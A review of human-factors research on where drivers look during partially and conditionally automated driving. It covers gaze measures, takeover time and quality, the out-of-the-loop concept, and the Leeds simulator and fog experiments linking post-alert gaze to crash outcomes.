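# Driver gaze on the road during partially and conditionally automated driving

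## Automation levels, glances and takeovers: the background

Driving automation is hardware and software that does some or all of the driving for a sustained period. In a common form, the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while a person in the driver's seat watches and stands ready to step in. That person has very little to do for long periods but occasionally has only a second or two to do something important. A driver who is reading a message at that moment may miss the need to act. Researchers have measured where drivers look while the car steers, in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads. They also want to know whether a driver's gaze before a failure predicts how quickly and how well the driver responds.

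### What the driver owes the car

SAE International, a professional association, introduced its scale of driving automation in 2014. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), according to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the education campaign PAVE. Questions about gaze arise mainly at Levels 2 and 3, where the car steers and controls its speed but still depends on a person.

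At Level 2, partial automation, the person is still driving, even with feet off the pedals, and cannot count on a warning before having to take over. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the driver's role as "you drive, you monitor". According to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver also decides when the automation should be on and takes back the whole task immediately whenever safety requires it.

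At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within set limits, for instance in a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may stop watching but must take over on request. Under *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (available from iTeh Standards), a 2021 joint standard from SAE and ISO, the international standards body, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after making the request. Drivers are allowed to look away because they have this time to respond. They must still be awake and able to notice the request, and should react without one to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre.

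A low share of gaze on the road is evidence of poor supervision at Level 2, but at Level 3 it may only show that drivers are using the car as its makers intended. If two drivers on the same motorway each look down at a phone for four seconds, an eye tracker would record the two glances identically. The Level 2 driver has stopped supervising a car that may well cope, but whose designers relied on a human to catch whatever it missed. At Level 3, the system is responsible for monitoring the road and requesting a takeover in time, so its design allows the driver to look away, although local law may still prohibit using a hand-held phone.

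Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which King (2026) reviewed in November in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, is a current Level 2 system. It drives from point to point, and the driver can nudge it through awkward spots. The industry calls such systems "Level 2++", but the SAE scale has no such level, and the driver has the same duty to watch as in any other Level 2 car.

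The nearest Level 3 equivalent in late 2026 is in China. In October, 雷 and 王 (2026) reported in *自动驾驶“下半场”！长安、蔚来、北汽等亮出“L3”* that the carmaker BAIC has a Level 3 system in regular pilot operation in Beijing. The approved model, the Arcfox Alpha S, may drive itself at up to 80 km/h, according to Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*. It is a production car in a supervised trial, and analysts in TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) stress that the Chinese tests are not commercial launches.

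BMW and Mercedes have pulled back from Level 3. From March 2024 BMW sold a Level 3 option that let drivers turn to other activities on motorways at up to 60 km/h, but it decided to drop the option from the 2026 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise's *BMW removes Level 3 from 7 Series*. Mercedes chose a Level 2++ system for the American 2026 S-Class instead of an updated Level 3 system, according to WardsAuto. An owner who trades an older S-Class with the Level 3 option for a new one may get a car that steers itself in many more places but loses permission to look away, because the level defines who is responsible for watching the road and is a poor guide to how capable the car is.

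### Failures, requests and the driver's own decision

Control can return to the driver in three quite different ways, and gaze has a different part in each.

In a silent failure, the automation stops working properly without alerting the driver. The car may drift across a faded lane line or fail to brake for a stationary vehicle while the dashboard still shows the automation as on. Many of these episodes are not formally malfunctions. The standard that iTeh Standards distributes excludes temporary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature from its definition of a system failure. The driver's role is to catch these lapses. Because no signal prompts the driver to look back at the road, one would expect gaze before the failure to matter most in these cases.

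A takeover request alerts the driver that the system has reached a limit. In the standard's example, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle and issues a request for the driver to steer around it. A Level 3 system with a failed radar sensor would likewise issue a request, slow down, and keep driving for several seconds. If the driver never responds, the car may stop in its lane. Lower-level systems can also give alerts, but they are not guaranteed to keep working for several seconds afterward. For example, a lane-keeping feature whose camera fails may show a message and switch off at the same instant. A request draws the driver's gaze to the road regardless of what the driver was doing, so earlier gaze can affect the outcome only through what the driver still has to find out or put down after the alert.

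Drivers also take over by choice, without a system failure or a takeover request, for example because an exit is coming up or a lorry is uncomfortably close. Gaze before these takeovers is hard to interpret because people who intend to take the wheel generally look at the road first, so the decision to take over may have caused the glance.

### Recording where a driver looks

Simulator studies mostly use an eye tracker, a set of cameras with software that estimates the direction of gaze many times a second. Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, recorded drivers in a University of Leeds simulator at 60 samples a second. An eye tracker gives gaze direction in degrees, precisely enough to distinguish the car ahead from the verge beside it, but it can lose track of the eyes when a driver looks down or wears sunglasses.

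On real roads, researchers often film the driver's face and have people label by hand whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror, the centre screen or a phone. This works better with poor images, but it is slow, the categories are coarse, and two coders may disagree about a brief glance.

The third instrument is the driver monitoring system that carmakers fit to production cars. It is typically a camera that estimates from the driver's head and eyes whether the driver is facing the road, and it issues an alert when the driver looks away for too long. The system is designed to trigger alerts, and its records show investigators how it classified the driver, which may differ from what the driver was looking at.

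All three can provide data on glances. A glance is the time the eyes stay on one area before moving to another. Eyes-off-road time is the time spent looking anywhere but the road ahead, either in a single glance or summed over a period. Percent road centre is the share of gaze that falls in a small circle around the point ahead where the driver usually looks. Researchers use circles of different sizes.

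Suppose an eye tracker records a driver using Level 2 automation for 20 seconds at 60 samples a second, giving 1,200 samples. The driver watches the road for 9 seconds, looks at a phone for 2.5, returns to the road for 4, checks the centre screen for 1.5, and watches the road for the last 3. The driver spends 2 of the 16 seconds of road-watching looking at a lorry joining from a slip road, outside the central circle.

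| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-off-road time, summed | 2.5 s + 1.5 s | 4 s, or 20% of the period |
| Longest off-road glance | the look at the phone | 2.5 s |
| Percent road centre, from all gaze samples | 840 of 1,200 samples | 70% |

The driver's eyes were on the road 80% of the time, but percent road centre is only 70% because it excludes the time spent looking at the lorry, which a good supervisor ought to have looked at. Lost data can instead inflate the score. If the tracker loses the eyes during the look at the phone and the analyst discards those 150 samples, percent road centre becomes 840 of 1,050, or 80%, and the driver appears more attentive because the worst glance is left out.

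A summed figure also leaves out how long each glance lasts and when it happens. Four one-second glances add up to the same 4 seconds, but at 100 km/h the car travels about 28 metres during each of them and about 70 metres during the single look at the phone. Whether a glance matters depends on whether it overlaps with the failure.

Some researchers calculate percent road centre from fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on a point, and leave out the rapid movements between them. If the same 20 seconds contained 50 fixations and 38 of them fell inside the circle, the fixation-based figure would be 76%, against 70% from raw gaze. Louw and Merat, citing earlier work by Wang and colleagues, note that the fixation-based version is less sensitive to changes in how demanding a task is. They preferred gaze dispersion, which measures how widely gaze scatters horizontally and vertically. But low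 dispersion does not show that a driver is watching the road, since gaze can be just as concentrated on a phone. Numbers from two studies are comparable only if both used the same measure, and differences in measure alone could explain a surprising amount of the apparent disagreement between studies.

### Takeover time and takeover quality

The usual definition of takeover time, from the international standard ISO 21959:2020, is the interval from the start of a takeover request to the start of manual driving. The start of manual driving can be interpreted in different ways. In a review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that some researchers end the interval when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others end it at the first deliberate input, which they generally detect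 when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel.

If a driver grips the wheel 1.4 seconds after the request and brakes at 2.3 seconds, both times are correct, but only the second is a takeover time when takeover is defined as deliberate input. Liang and colleagues prefer this definition, partly because the time to get hands on the wheel varies little across situations and seems closer to a reflex. The thresholds for deliberate input are still rough, because a startled jerk can turn the wheel more than 2 degrees as easily as a considered manoeuvre can.

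Takeover time is measured from the takeover request, but in a silent failure the automation fails without issuing one. Researchers studying silent failures therefore have to time the driver's response from another event, such as when the car begins to drift or an obstacle comes into view. These response times include the time the driver takes to notice the problem, so they should not be averaged with times measured from a request.

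Takeover quality describes how well the driver handles the car: whether it crashes, how hard it brakes, whether it leaves its lane, and how short the time to collision becomes (the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or path). A faster takeover can be a worse one. For example, a driver who swerves into the path of a car in the next lane 1.5 seconds after a request has half the takeover time of a driver who checks the mirror and changes lane safely at 3 seconds, but the takeover quality is worse.

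Average takeover times range from under one second to almost twenty across studies. Much of this variation comes from the time budget the experimenters set, which is the interval between the takeover request and the point where the automation disengages. Liang and colleagues report that short budgets tend to produce fast takeovers and poor driving, while longer budgets produce slower and better takeovers, up to a point where extra time stops helping. A short takeover time may therefore mean that the driver faced an emergency. Louw and Merat add that a driver who grabs the wheel at an alarm may only be reacting to the alarm, without yet understanding what is happening on the road. Even if gaze before a request predicted takeover time, it might not predict crashes.

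### Out of the loop

Researchers often explain poor takeovers by saying that the driver was "out of the loop". The phrase came from aviation, and for years some researchers applied it to anyone whose hands and feet had left the controls, while others applied it only to drivers who had stopped paying attention. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), an international working group that included researchers from several carmakers, set out to define the phrase in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* and found that they disagreed about what the loop was.

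They settled on two components, physical control of the car and monitoring of the driving situation, which includes both the traffic and what the automation is doing. A driver who does both is in the loop. A driver who has handed over control but keeps monitoring is *on* the loop. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop. By this definition, that includes someone who is steering by hand while daydreaming, though research on automation is mostly about people who have also given up control. Merat and colleagues see these states as parts of a continuum.

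As soon as the car steers and manages its own speed, the driver loses physical control and no longer feels the road through the wheel or makes the small corrections that keep a manual driver involved in driving. Loss of awareness may or may not follow. Louw and Merat suggest that losing physical control can contribute to it, so that the mind of a driver with nothing to do wanders even without a phone to look at.

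Level 2 requires the driver to stay on the loop, while Level 3 deliberately takes the driver out of the loop. Merat and colleagues warn that real Level 3 systems may fall short of their design and that the driver might then have to keep monitoring to be ready for a takeover request, which would defeat much of the purpose of Level 3.

Gaze is the most common evidence of monitoring, but it shows a lack of monitoring more reliably than it shows monitoring. A driver looking at a phone is almost certainly not following the traffic, but a driver looking at the road may still be thinking about something else. Monitoring in Merat and colleagues' sense requires understanding how the situation will develop, and cameras do not record that understanding.

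Inferring from a driver's response that they were out of the loop also risks circular reasoning. Merat and colleagues allow researchers to assume that drivers were out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they would in manual driving. Under that rule, being out of the loop cannot explain a late response, because the late response is the only evidence that the driver was out of the loop. Merat and colleagues also want a measure of monitoring to confirm whether a driver was on the loop or out of it. A record of where the driver looked before anything went wrong can provide that measure and avoid the circularity, because it does not depend on how the driver then responded.

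## Early simulator experiments: where drivers look when the car steers

Two years before SAE introduced its levels, Carsten, Lai and colleagues at the University of Leeds automated speed control and steering separately in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (2012). They gave some drivers a car that managed its own speed and others a car that steered itself, and let them decide how much attention to give the road.

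### The Leeds motorway experiment

The 49 drivers sat in a Jaguar cab inside a simulator dome that moved to reproduce the forces of driving. Each drove the same 55 miles of three-lane motorway three times, taking about 45 minutes each time. Everyone drove manually first. On the second drive, 25 drivers steered themselves but had adaptive cruise control, which holds the car's speed and its distance from any vehicle ahead. The other 24 controlled the speed while the car steered. On the third drive, everyone had both adaptive cruise control and automatic steering.

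Drivers could watch a DVD, read a magazine, do a crossword, eat, put on makeup or listen to the radio whenever they felt comfortable. The researchers told them to take the same care as on a real road, but also that the automation was 100% reliable, so drivers who started a film were arguably acting on what they had been told. In today's terms, the instruction to take care fits Level 2, but the promise of reliability sounds more like Level 3.

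An eye tracker recorded how much of each driver's gaze fell within 6 degrees of the point where that driver had looked most often over the surrounding minute. This measure, percent road centre, averaged 72% in manual driving and 53% with both systems on, according to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, a review of the early research by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014). In both groups, the average with one system on fell in between. Over 45 minutes, this means time away from the road centre grew from about 13 minutes to 21, though drivers spent some of that time looking at mirrors and traffic in the next lane. The true shift may be larger because the definition, taken literally, would count a screen as the "road centre" if a driver watched a film on it for most of a minute.

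The two groups differed most clearly in how long they had the DVD running.

| Group | Manual | One system | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed automated first | 3.5% of the drive | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Steering automated first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Automating speed barely changed how much drivers used the DVD, while automating steering raised it about elevenfold. Eating also increased more with automated steering. The steering group had 3 instances of eating in manual driving, 22 when the car steered and 33 when it controlled both steering and speed. The speed group had 9 in manual driving, 17 when the car controlled speed and 14 when it controlled both. Carsten and colleagues concluded that automated steering frees drivers' attention more than automated speed does.

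The gaze data support that conclusion less firmly than the DVD figures do. With one system on, the steering group looked at the road centre less than the speed group did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and neither was the difference in DVD use. Measured in standard deviations, road-centre gaze fell slightly less from the manual drive in the steering group (0.50) than in the speed group (0.65).

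The results for the 24 drivers who never switched on the DVD fit the conclusion better. Their gaze also moved away from the road centre, so the film cannot fully explain the shift. In the steering group, most of the shift came as soon as the car steered, and adding automatic speed control made little difference. In the speed group, the shift came in two roughly equal steps. But the published test statistics imply that only five of these drivers in the steering group had complete gaze records for all three drives.

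The fixed order of the drives is another weakness. Carsten and colleagues chose it to see how experience with one system carried over to the next, but it meant drivers always used full automation on their third trip down the same road. Eyelid measurements showed no steady build-up of fatigue. Boredom is harder to rule out, and a bored driver might well have started a film whatever the level of automation.

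### Why steering holds the eyes

Carsten and colleagues attribute the difference to how far ahead a driver has to see. Holding a speed on an open motorway is mostly a feedback task, in which the driver notices that the car has sped up or slowed down and corrects it. Steering also needs preview, because the driver has to read the shape of the road ahead and turn the wheel to match it.

Steering errors also grow faster. At 70 mph, a car pointing one degree away from its lane drifts sideways by about 55 centimetres every second. If it has 90 centimetres to spare, it reaches the lane line in less than two seconds. By contrast, a car gaining one metre per second on a vehicle 60 metres ahead takes a minute to reach it. De Winter and colleagues cite work from 1984 indicating that people who steer by hand need to look at the road and make a correction at least every 3 seconds. A driver with only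 adaptive cruise control still has to steer, and so can glance at a screen but not follow a film.

How much looking a task requires is separate from how dangerous it is to do badly. In a 1970 analysis that Carsten and colleagues discuss, experts scored the criticality of driving tasks from −20 to +20. They gave lane-keeping +5 and keeping a safe following distance up to +16. Someone predicting gaze from those scores would have expected automatic speed control to free drivers' eyes more than automatic steering.

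An older experiment, published by Young and Stanton in 1997, gives the explanation some independent support, although it measured workload rather than gaze. They compared the same four combinations of manual and automatic control on a simulated rural road and varied the order, which removes one objection to the Leeds design. With adaptive cruise control alone, drivers' workload was about the same as in manual driving. Automatic steering reduced it, with or without automatic speed control.

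De Winter and colleagues found a similar jump when they pooled results from many experiments. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 in manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 when the car also steered. In experiments where drivers did visual tasks on a screen at their own pace, they completed 12% more tasks with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161% more with both functions automated. These averages cannot show that automating steering matters more than automating speed, because they include no condition in which the car only steered. Perhaps attention drops sharply whenever drivers lose their last control task, whichever one it is. The steering-only drives at Leeds tested that possibility, and DVD use rose even though drivers still controlled the speed.

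Speed was also unusually easy to control on the simulated motorway at Leeds, because there was rarely a vehicle directly ahead and the surrounding traffic never interfered. A driver whose car only steers would have much more reason to look up in a dense queue, where the car in front may brake at any moment.

### A test track and the wider record

Llaneras, Salinger and Green studied where drivers look in a real car on a test track and presented their results at the 2013 Driving Assessment Conference. They compared adaptive cruise control alone with a system that also kept the car centred in its lane, which would now count as Level 2. General Motors and the US Federal Highway Administration sponsored the project.

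Drivers spent 33% more time looking away from the road ahead when the car steered than when they used adaptive cruise control. This increase is relative, so 20% of the time with cruise control would become about 27%. The researchers used large head turns to infer when drivers looked away, so they would have missed a driver who looked down at a phone while keeping the head still.

"Excessive" off-road glances also grew longer, by 27% on average, according to Dingus's slide presentation on the project, *Human Factors Studies of Next-generation Vehicular Technology*, which doesn't define a cut-off for "excessive". At that rate, a 3-second glance would last 3.8 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h would travel about 22 metres further while the driver looked away. For a driver who is supposed to be supervising, this increase may matter more than the 33%.

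De Winter and colleagues report that of the 12 drivers with automated steering, ten reached into a rear compartment, eight ate and six texted or wrote emails. Only one or two did any of these things with adaptive cruise control. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the drives with automated steering lasted one and a half to two hours, about twice as long as the others, so drivers had more time to get hungry or check a phone.

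De Winter and colleagues also compared gaze findings across studies. For cars that controlled both speed and steering, every comparison they found pointed towards drivers looking less at the road centre or scattering their gaze more. This evidence was limited and too varied to pool, and some of it came from the same Leeds laboratory. For adaptive cruise control alone, they called the gaze evidence inconclusive. Field trials also disagreed about secondary tasks. In one, drivers were about three times as likely to be doing something else with cruise control on as in manual driving, while in another they spent 19% of their time on secondary tasks in both conditions.

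One small simulator experiment in the review helps to explain why drivers look at the road less when the car is driving. Barnard and Lai told 12 drivers which task to do, so differences in gaze could not come from drivers choosing more absorbing tasks. While watching a video, drivers looked at the road centre 40% of the time when the car was driving and 62% when they drove themselves. While reading a map, the figures were 20% and 47%. Automation seems both to encourage people to pick up other tasks and to remove the need to keep looking up from them.

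Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where drivers cannot be hurt if they look away at the wrong moment and may reasonably trust the experimenters more than anyone should trust a car. A simulator study by the team that ran the test-track experiment found a much stronger effect, with drivers making two to three times as many large head turns with automated steering as with adaptive cruise control. Head turns and time spent looking away are different measures, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much simulators exaggerate the effect. People are not always cautious in real cars either. In a Japanese test-track experiment described by de Winter and colleagues, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car, although the researchers had warned them that its steering could fail.

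The drives were also short, and the technology was new to almost everyone. In the experiments that de Winter and colleagues pooled, total driving time, including practice, averaged one hour and never exceeded three. People may watch an unfamiliar system closely because they do not trust it yet, or they may look away more because trying out their new freedom is the interesting part of the session. In a later four-week road trial, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, two of the three groups had higher odds of distraction or hands-free driving in the second two weeks with partial automation than in the first two, so a single session would have understated the problem, at least for those drivers. Observing people in cars they own would avoid some of these difficulties.

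Another limitation of the Leeds experiment was that its automation never failed. The experiment could therefore show that drivers looked away, but not whether they would have crashed. The same laboratory later studied this question using simulated hazards.

### What the eyes do when they stay on the road

Percent road centre counts looks at the lane ahead equally whether or not the driver is steering. In manual driving, drivers use these looks to guide the car. On a bend, they mostly look at places the car will reach in one to three seconds. They pick a point on the path, follow it with their eyes for a fraction of a second as it comes closer, then switch to a new point further on. Tuhkanen, Pekkanen and Rinkkala (2019), in *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering*, recorded gaze consistent with this pattern in 15 people steering along a winding path. Researchers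 call these looks guiding fixations and distinguish them from occasional look-ahead fixations on places further away, which help a driver to anticipate.

If drivers use guiding fixations to steer, they should need fewer of them when the car does the steering. Schnebelen, Lappi and Mole (2019), in *Looking at the Road When Driving Around Bends*, compared manual and automated steering in a simulator. As expected, the share of look-ahead fixations was higher with automation, rising from 8.4% to 17.7% on the approach to a bend and from 4.5% to 32.3% in the bend.

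An automated car may take a different line through a bend than its driver would, which changes what the driver sees. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, avoided this problem by recording each driver's steering and playing it back. The 11 drivers circled a simulated oval track at 8 metres per second. Sometimes they steered, and sometimes the car replayed either one of their own earlier runs or a run that was the same for everyone. During the automated stretches they kept their hands on the wheel, ready to take over.

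Mole and colleagues expressed gaze as time headway, the time the car would take to reach the point the driver was looking at. It averaged 2.00 seconds in manual driving, 2.17 in the replays and 2.22 in the standard runs. At that speed, drivers were looking less than two metres further ahead when the car steered. The researchers put the probability that the difference was real at about 95% for the replays and 98% for the standard runs. The share of guiding fixations fell slightly, from 75% in manual driving to 72% in the replays and 70% in the standard runs. Drivers still followed points along the path and jumped to new ones, but they held each point for slightly less time.

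So automation need not change much about how people look at a road, provided that they are looking at it. The experiment made it easy to keep looking at the road. Drivers saw a bare green plane with white lines and had no traffic, phone or film to distract them. Each lap took less than a minute, and they steered manually for about half of it. The experiment tested how removing the steering affects gaze, and it provides little evidence about what drivers would do if they had something more interesting to look at.

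Mole and colleagues point out that some of this gaze pattern could be a reflex, since people watching moving scenes on video also tend to follow the motion with their eyes. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that the drivers were monitoring the car as carefully as if they were steering it. Whether or not it is a reflex, drivers can produce it without steering, so it is poor evidence that they are ready to take the wheel. Mole and colleagues suggest that a departure from the pattern might instead be a sign that the driver has stopped monitoring closely.

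Schnebelen, Charron and Mars (2020) tried to estimate from gaze whether drivers were out of the loop. Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*, cite this study as evidence that out-of-the-loop drivers look more at the area below the windscreen. This helps camera-based monitoring, because a lowered gaze is much easier to detect than a missing fixation on a bend. But a gaze-based estimate is only as good as the separate measure of the driver's state that researchers fit it to.

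Dillmann and colleagues tested whether drivers would look at the road more if they took part in lane changes. In a BMW simulator, 85 company employees rode in a Level 3 car with a trivia quiz to play, and the lane changes on each ride were either automatic, shared with the car or fully manual. Compared with automatic lane changes, shared ones reduced gaze off the road by 6.0% and manual ones by 6.6%. The result fits the idea that people look where they need to act, but the effect was small. Each ride of about twelve and a half minutes included only four lane changes, and drivers did no steering in between.

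## The Leeds fog experiments: gaze after an alert and crash outcome

It is hard to tell how looking away from the road affects driving when drivers choose when to do it, because a cautious driver may both watch the road more and brake sooner. Researchers at the University of Leeds removed that choice by hiding a simulated motorway behind grey fog while the car drove itself. They then cleared the fog and recorded where drivers looked next and whether they hit a braking car.

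### The fog method

In *Were they in the loop during automated driving?* (2017), Louw, Madigan and colleagues studied 75 drivers in five groups of 15. The simulated car had Level 2 automation that steered and held 70 mph in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. Drivers could take over by pressing a button, braking or turning the wheel more than 2 degrees.

Each automated drive lasted about 20 minutes and contained six events. An event began with 30 seconds of ordinary automated driving, followed by about 100 seconds in which the groups had different experiences:

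- **No fog:** drivers had a clear view and nothing to do.
- **Memory task:** drivers had a clear view but listened to a string of digits and repeated the last one aloud.
- **Light fog:** a translucent grey filter left only nearby traffic visible.
- **Heavy fog:** an opaque grey filter hid the road completely.
- **Heavy fog with quiz:** questions from online IQ tests appeared on the opaque filter, and drivers answered aloud.

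The fog also hid the dashboard symbols for the automation, although drivers could bring them back for 2 seconds by pulling the indicator stalk.

Seven seconds before the end of this period, a car moved into the lane ahead. Then the fog cleared, a tone sounded and a steering-wheel symbol on the dashboard flashed yellow. Louw and colleagues called this an "uncertainty alert". Unlike a takeover request, it left the decision to the drivers, who were supposed to watch the road and step in if necessary. The researchers wanted to see whether drivers recognised a hazard, not just whether they reacted to an alarm.

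Three seconds after the alert, the car ahead sped up or changed lane in four of the six events, and the danger passed. In the second and sixth events it braked at 5 m/s², leaving 3 seconds to collision, and a driver who did nothing would hit it. A continuous alarm sounded when 2 seconds remained.

All participants also drove the same road manually, without fog, half of them before the automated drive and half after it. Those who drove manually first had already encountered the braking car when they met it under automation.

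### Who crashed

| Condition before the alert | Crashes, first braking event | Crashes, second braking event |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Memory task | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Light fog | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Heavy fog | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Heavy fog with quiz | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All drivers | 19 of 75 | 4 of 75 |

In the first braking event, drivers who had spent 100 seconds looking at quiz questions crashed less often than drivers who had a clear view throughout. The differences in crashes between the groups were not statistically significant in either event (p = 0.073 and p = 0.064), and Louw and colleagues concluded that condition and crash outcome were not associated.

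Groups of 15 are too small to support that conclusion. Five crashes among 15 drivers are compatible with a true crash rate from about 12% to 62%. The experiment could easily have missed a large effect of heavy fog, and heavy fog may have had one, since there were seven crashes after heavy fog and one after light fog.

The quiz group's good result could also be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test on two crashes against five gives a p-value of about 0.39. *Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017), a second analysis of the same 75 drivers, reports that the quiz group also differed in age and sex. Its members were 29 years old on average, compared with 36 to 39 in the other groups, and 11 of the 15 were women. The quiz appeared on the screen in front of the driver, close to where the car ahead would become visible. A driver looking down at a phone has to move their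 eyes much further to look back at the road, so the result is weak evidence about phone use.

The memory task made almost no difference to crashes. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues note in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* that some studies find no effect of high mental workload on takeovers, while others find later responses and more crashes.

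*Driver Inattention During Vehicle Automation* (Louw, Kountouriotis and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper, also reported crashes in manual driving. Its 30 drivers, apparently the same light-fog and heavy-fog groups, crashed in 13 of 60 braking events after automation and in 4 of 60 when driving manually. (The 2015 paper reports one more light-fog crash than the later one.) Because the manual drives had no fog, the comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from the effect of not seeing the road.

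### Gaze, second by second

Louw and colleagues then compared the 19 drivers who crashed in the first braking event with those who did not, regardless of fog condition. They used the fixation-based version of percent road centre, with a 6-degree circle.

In the last second before the alert, drivers who went on to crash and drivers who avoided a crash did not differ in the share of their fixations that fell on the road centre. Over the next two seconds, that share was only 51% in the crash group, while in the other group it was 70.5% in the first second and 84% in the second. In the third second, the crash group reached 97%, against 71.3% for the others. The crash group's share stayed high for two more seconds while the car ahead braked, then dropped in the sixth, possibly because drivers were making a late attempt to get out of the way. The other group's share rose gradually over those seconds.

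In this experiment, drivers who crashed differed from those who did not in their gaze just after the alert, but not just before it. Louw and colleagues attribute the difference to how drivers came back into the loop. Equal scores before the alert do not mean that all drivers knew equally much about the traffic, because the 30 drivers in heavy fog saw only grey when they looked at the road centre in that second.

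Averaged over all six seconds, the two groups looked at the road centre about equally (p = 0.526), so a summed score would not have shown the difference.

In the third second, before the car ahead had begun to brake, almost all the drivers who would hit it were already looking towards it. Looking elsewhere when the brake lights came on therefore cannot explain their crashes. Louw and colleagues suggest that these drivers were either overwhelmed by an unexpected situation or trusted the car to deal with it.

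By a rough calculation, drivers who looked away early were about three times as likely to crash as those looking ahead, but a monitoring system that relied on this sign alone would miss about half of the crashes. The calculation assumes that each driver was either looking at the road centre or elsewhere in the second second, in the proportions above. About 9 of the 19 drivers who crashed would then have been looking elsewhere, as would about 9 of the 56 who did not crash. Roughly half of the drivers looking elsewhere would therefore have crashed, compared with about one in six of those looking ahead.

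### How quickly gaze recovers

The fog changed where drivers looked, but only while it lasted. Louw and Merat analysed 60 of the drivers, leaving out the memory-task group. They found that drivers in heavy fog moved their eyes up and down more than the others, apparently checking the dashboard while they waited for the road to become visible again. Drivers in light fog kept their eyes almost entirely on the road centre and seemed to ignore the dashboard. Louw and Merat suspect that these drivers trusted the car least, which would fit their low crash count.

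These differences vanished quickly. In the three seconds after the alert, horizontal and vertical gaze dispersion did not differ among the four groups or from manual driving. Percent road centre was lower in the two heavy-fog groups than in the others during the first second, but the gap had closed by the next second, and a measure taken over three seconds can easily miss such a short difference.

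Drivers' gaze therefore recovered within about two seconds, but their decisions took longer. According to *Coming Back into the Loop*, drivers switched off the automation an average of 3.7 seconds after the alert with a clear view and 4.5 seconds after it with heavy fog. By then, the groups had been looking at the road in much the same way for a couple of seconds.

### When drivers acted, and how hard

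Drivers often touched the brake or the wheel in ways that would not help them avoid a crash, so Louw and colleagues also timed the start of the first clear evasive manoeuvre. The groups did not differ on this measure, with averages between 4.7 and 5.1 seconds after the alert. Drivers with a clear view took over early and then waited more than a second before acting, about twice as long as drivers coming out of heavy fog.

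Drivers who crashed generally began to act when the situation was more urgent. Louw and colleagues measured urgency as inverse time to collision, the closing speed divided by the gap. A driver closing at 9 metres per second on a car 30 metres ahead has an inverse time to collision of 0.3 per second, or 3.3 seconds to impact. It roughly tracks how fast the car ahead appears to grow, which drivers can see directly. Every driver who crashed began to act after inverse time to collision had passed about 0.3 per second, while most of the others acted sooner.

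Drivers responded with appropriate strength, pressing the brake or turning the wheel faster in more urgent situations. Louw and colleagues detected no effect of fog on this pattern. Drivers could still judge how hard to brake after using automation, but some started too late to avoid a crash.

Other drivers started to respond just as late but avoided crashing by steering. Of the 124 responses in the analysis, 68 were mainly steering, 36 were mainly braking and 20 were braking followed by steering. All the crashes in the analysis involved drivers who only braked, partly because a car can still swerve around an obstacle when it is too close to stop.

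Another possible explanation for the gaze data is that some drivers were considering steering rather than braking. A driver who is thinking of changing lane has to check the next lane, and each check lowers percent road centre. Louw and Merat found that, in the automated drives, the horizontal scatter of gaze after the car ahead braked rose from 4.0 degrees in the first braking event to 6.8 degrees in the second. They think that drivers had learned what was coming and were looking for somewhere to go. Similarly, the drivers who scored 71% in the third second of the first event may have been looking for a way out, while those who scored 97% stared at the car they were about to hit. If so, a monitoring system that treated a high score as a good sign at that moment would have been wrong.

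No one has shown a link between scattered early gaze and late braking in individual drivers. Louw and colleagues say only that scattered early gaze may have contributed to late braking, and that the link needs further research.

### How well the evidence holds up

The evidence is stronger for the early gap in gaze than for the later reversal. Louw and colleagues compared the crash and no-crash groups in each of six seconds, and each added comparison raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. A standard correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008. The gap in second two meets that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the reversal in second three, at about 0.03, does not.

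These percentages are based on little data. A fixation had to last at least 200 milliseconds to count, so each driver could contribute at most five per second. The published statistics for the main analysis imply 67 drivers, not 75, presumably because some gaze records were incomplete. The percentages are also group averages, so they cannot show that any individual's gaze was "erratic", as the 2017 paper describes it. *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Louw, 2017), a doctoral thesis that brings the experiments together, says more cautiously that the drivers who crashed were late to look at the hazard.

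Louw also notes that the circle was just large enough to enclose the back of the car ahead when the alert began. As the gap closed, the car extended beyond the circle, so a driver looking at the edge of the car could count as looking away from the road centre. Once a driver started to change lane, the circle might not have contained the hazard at all. The scores are therefore less reliable after the car ahead braked than before.

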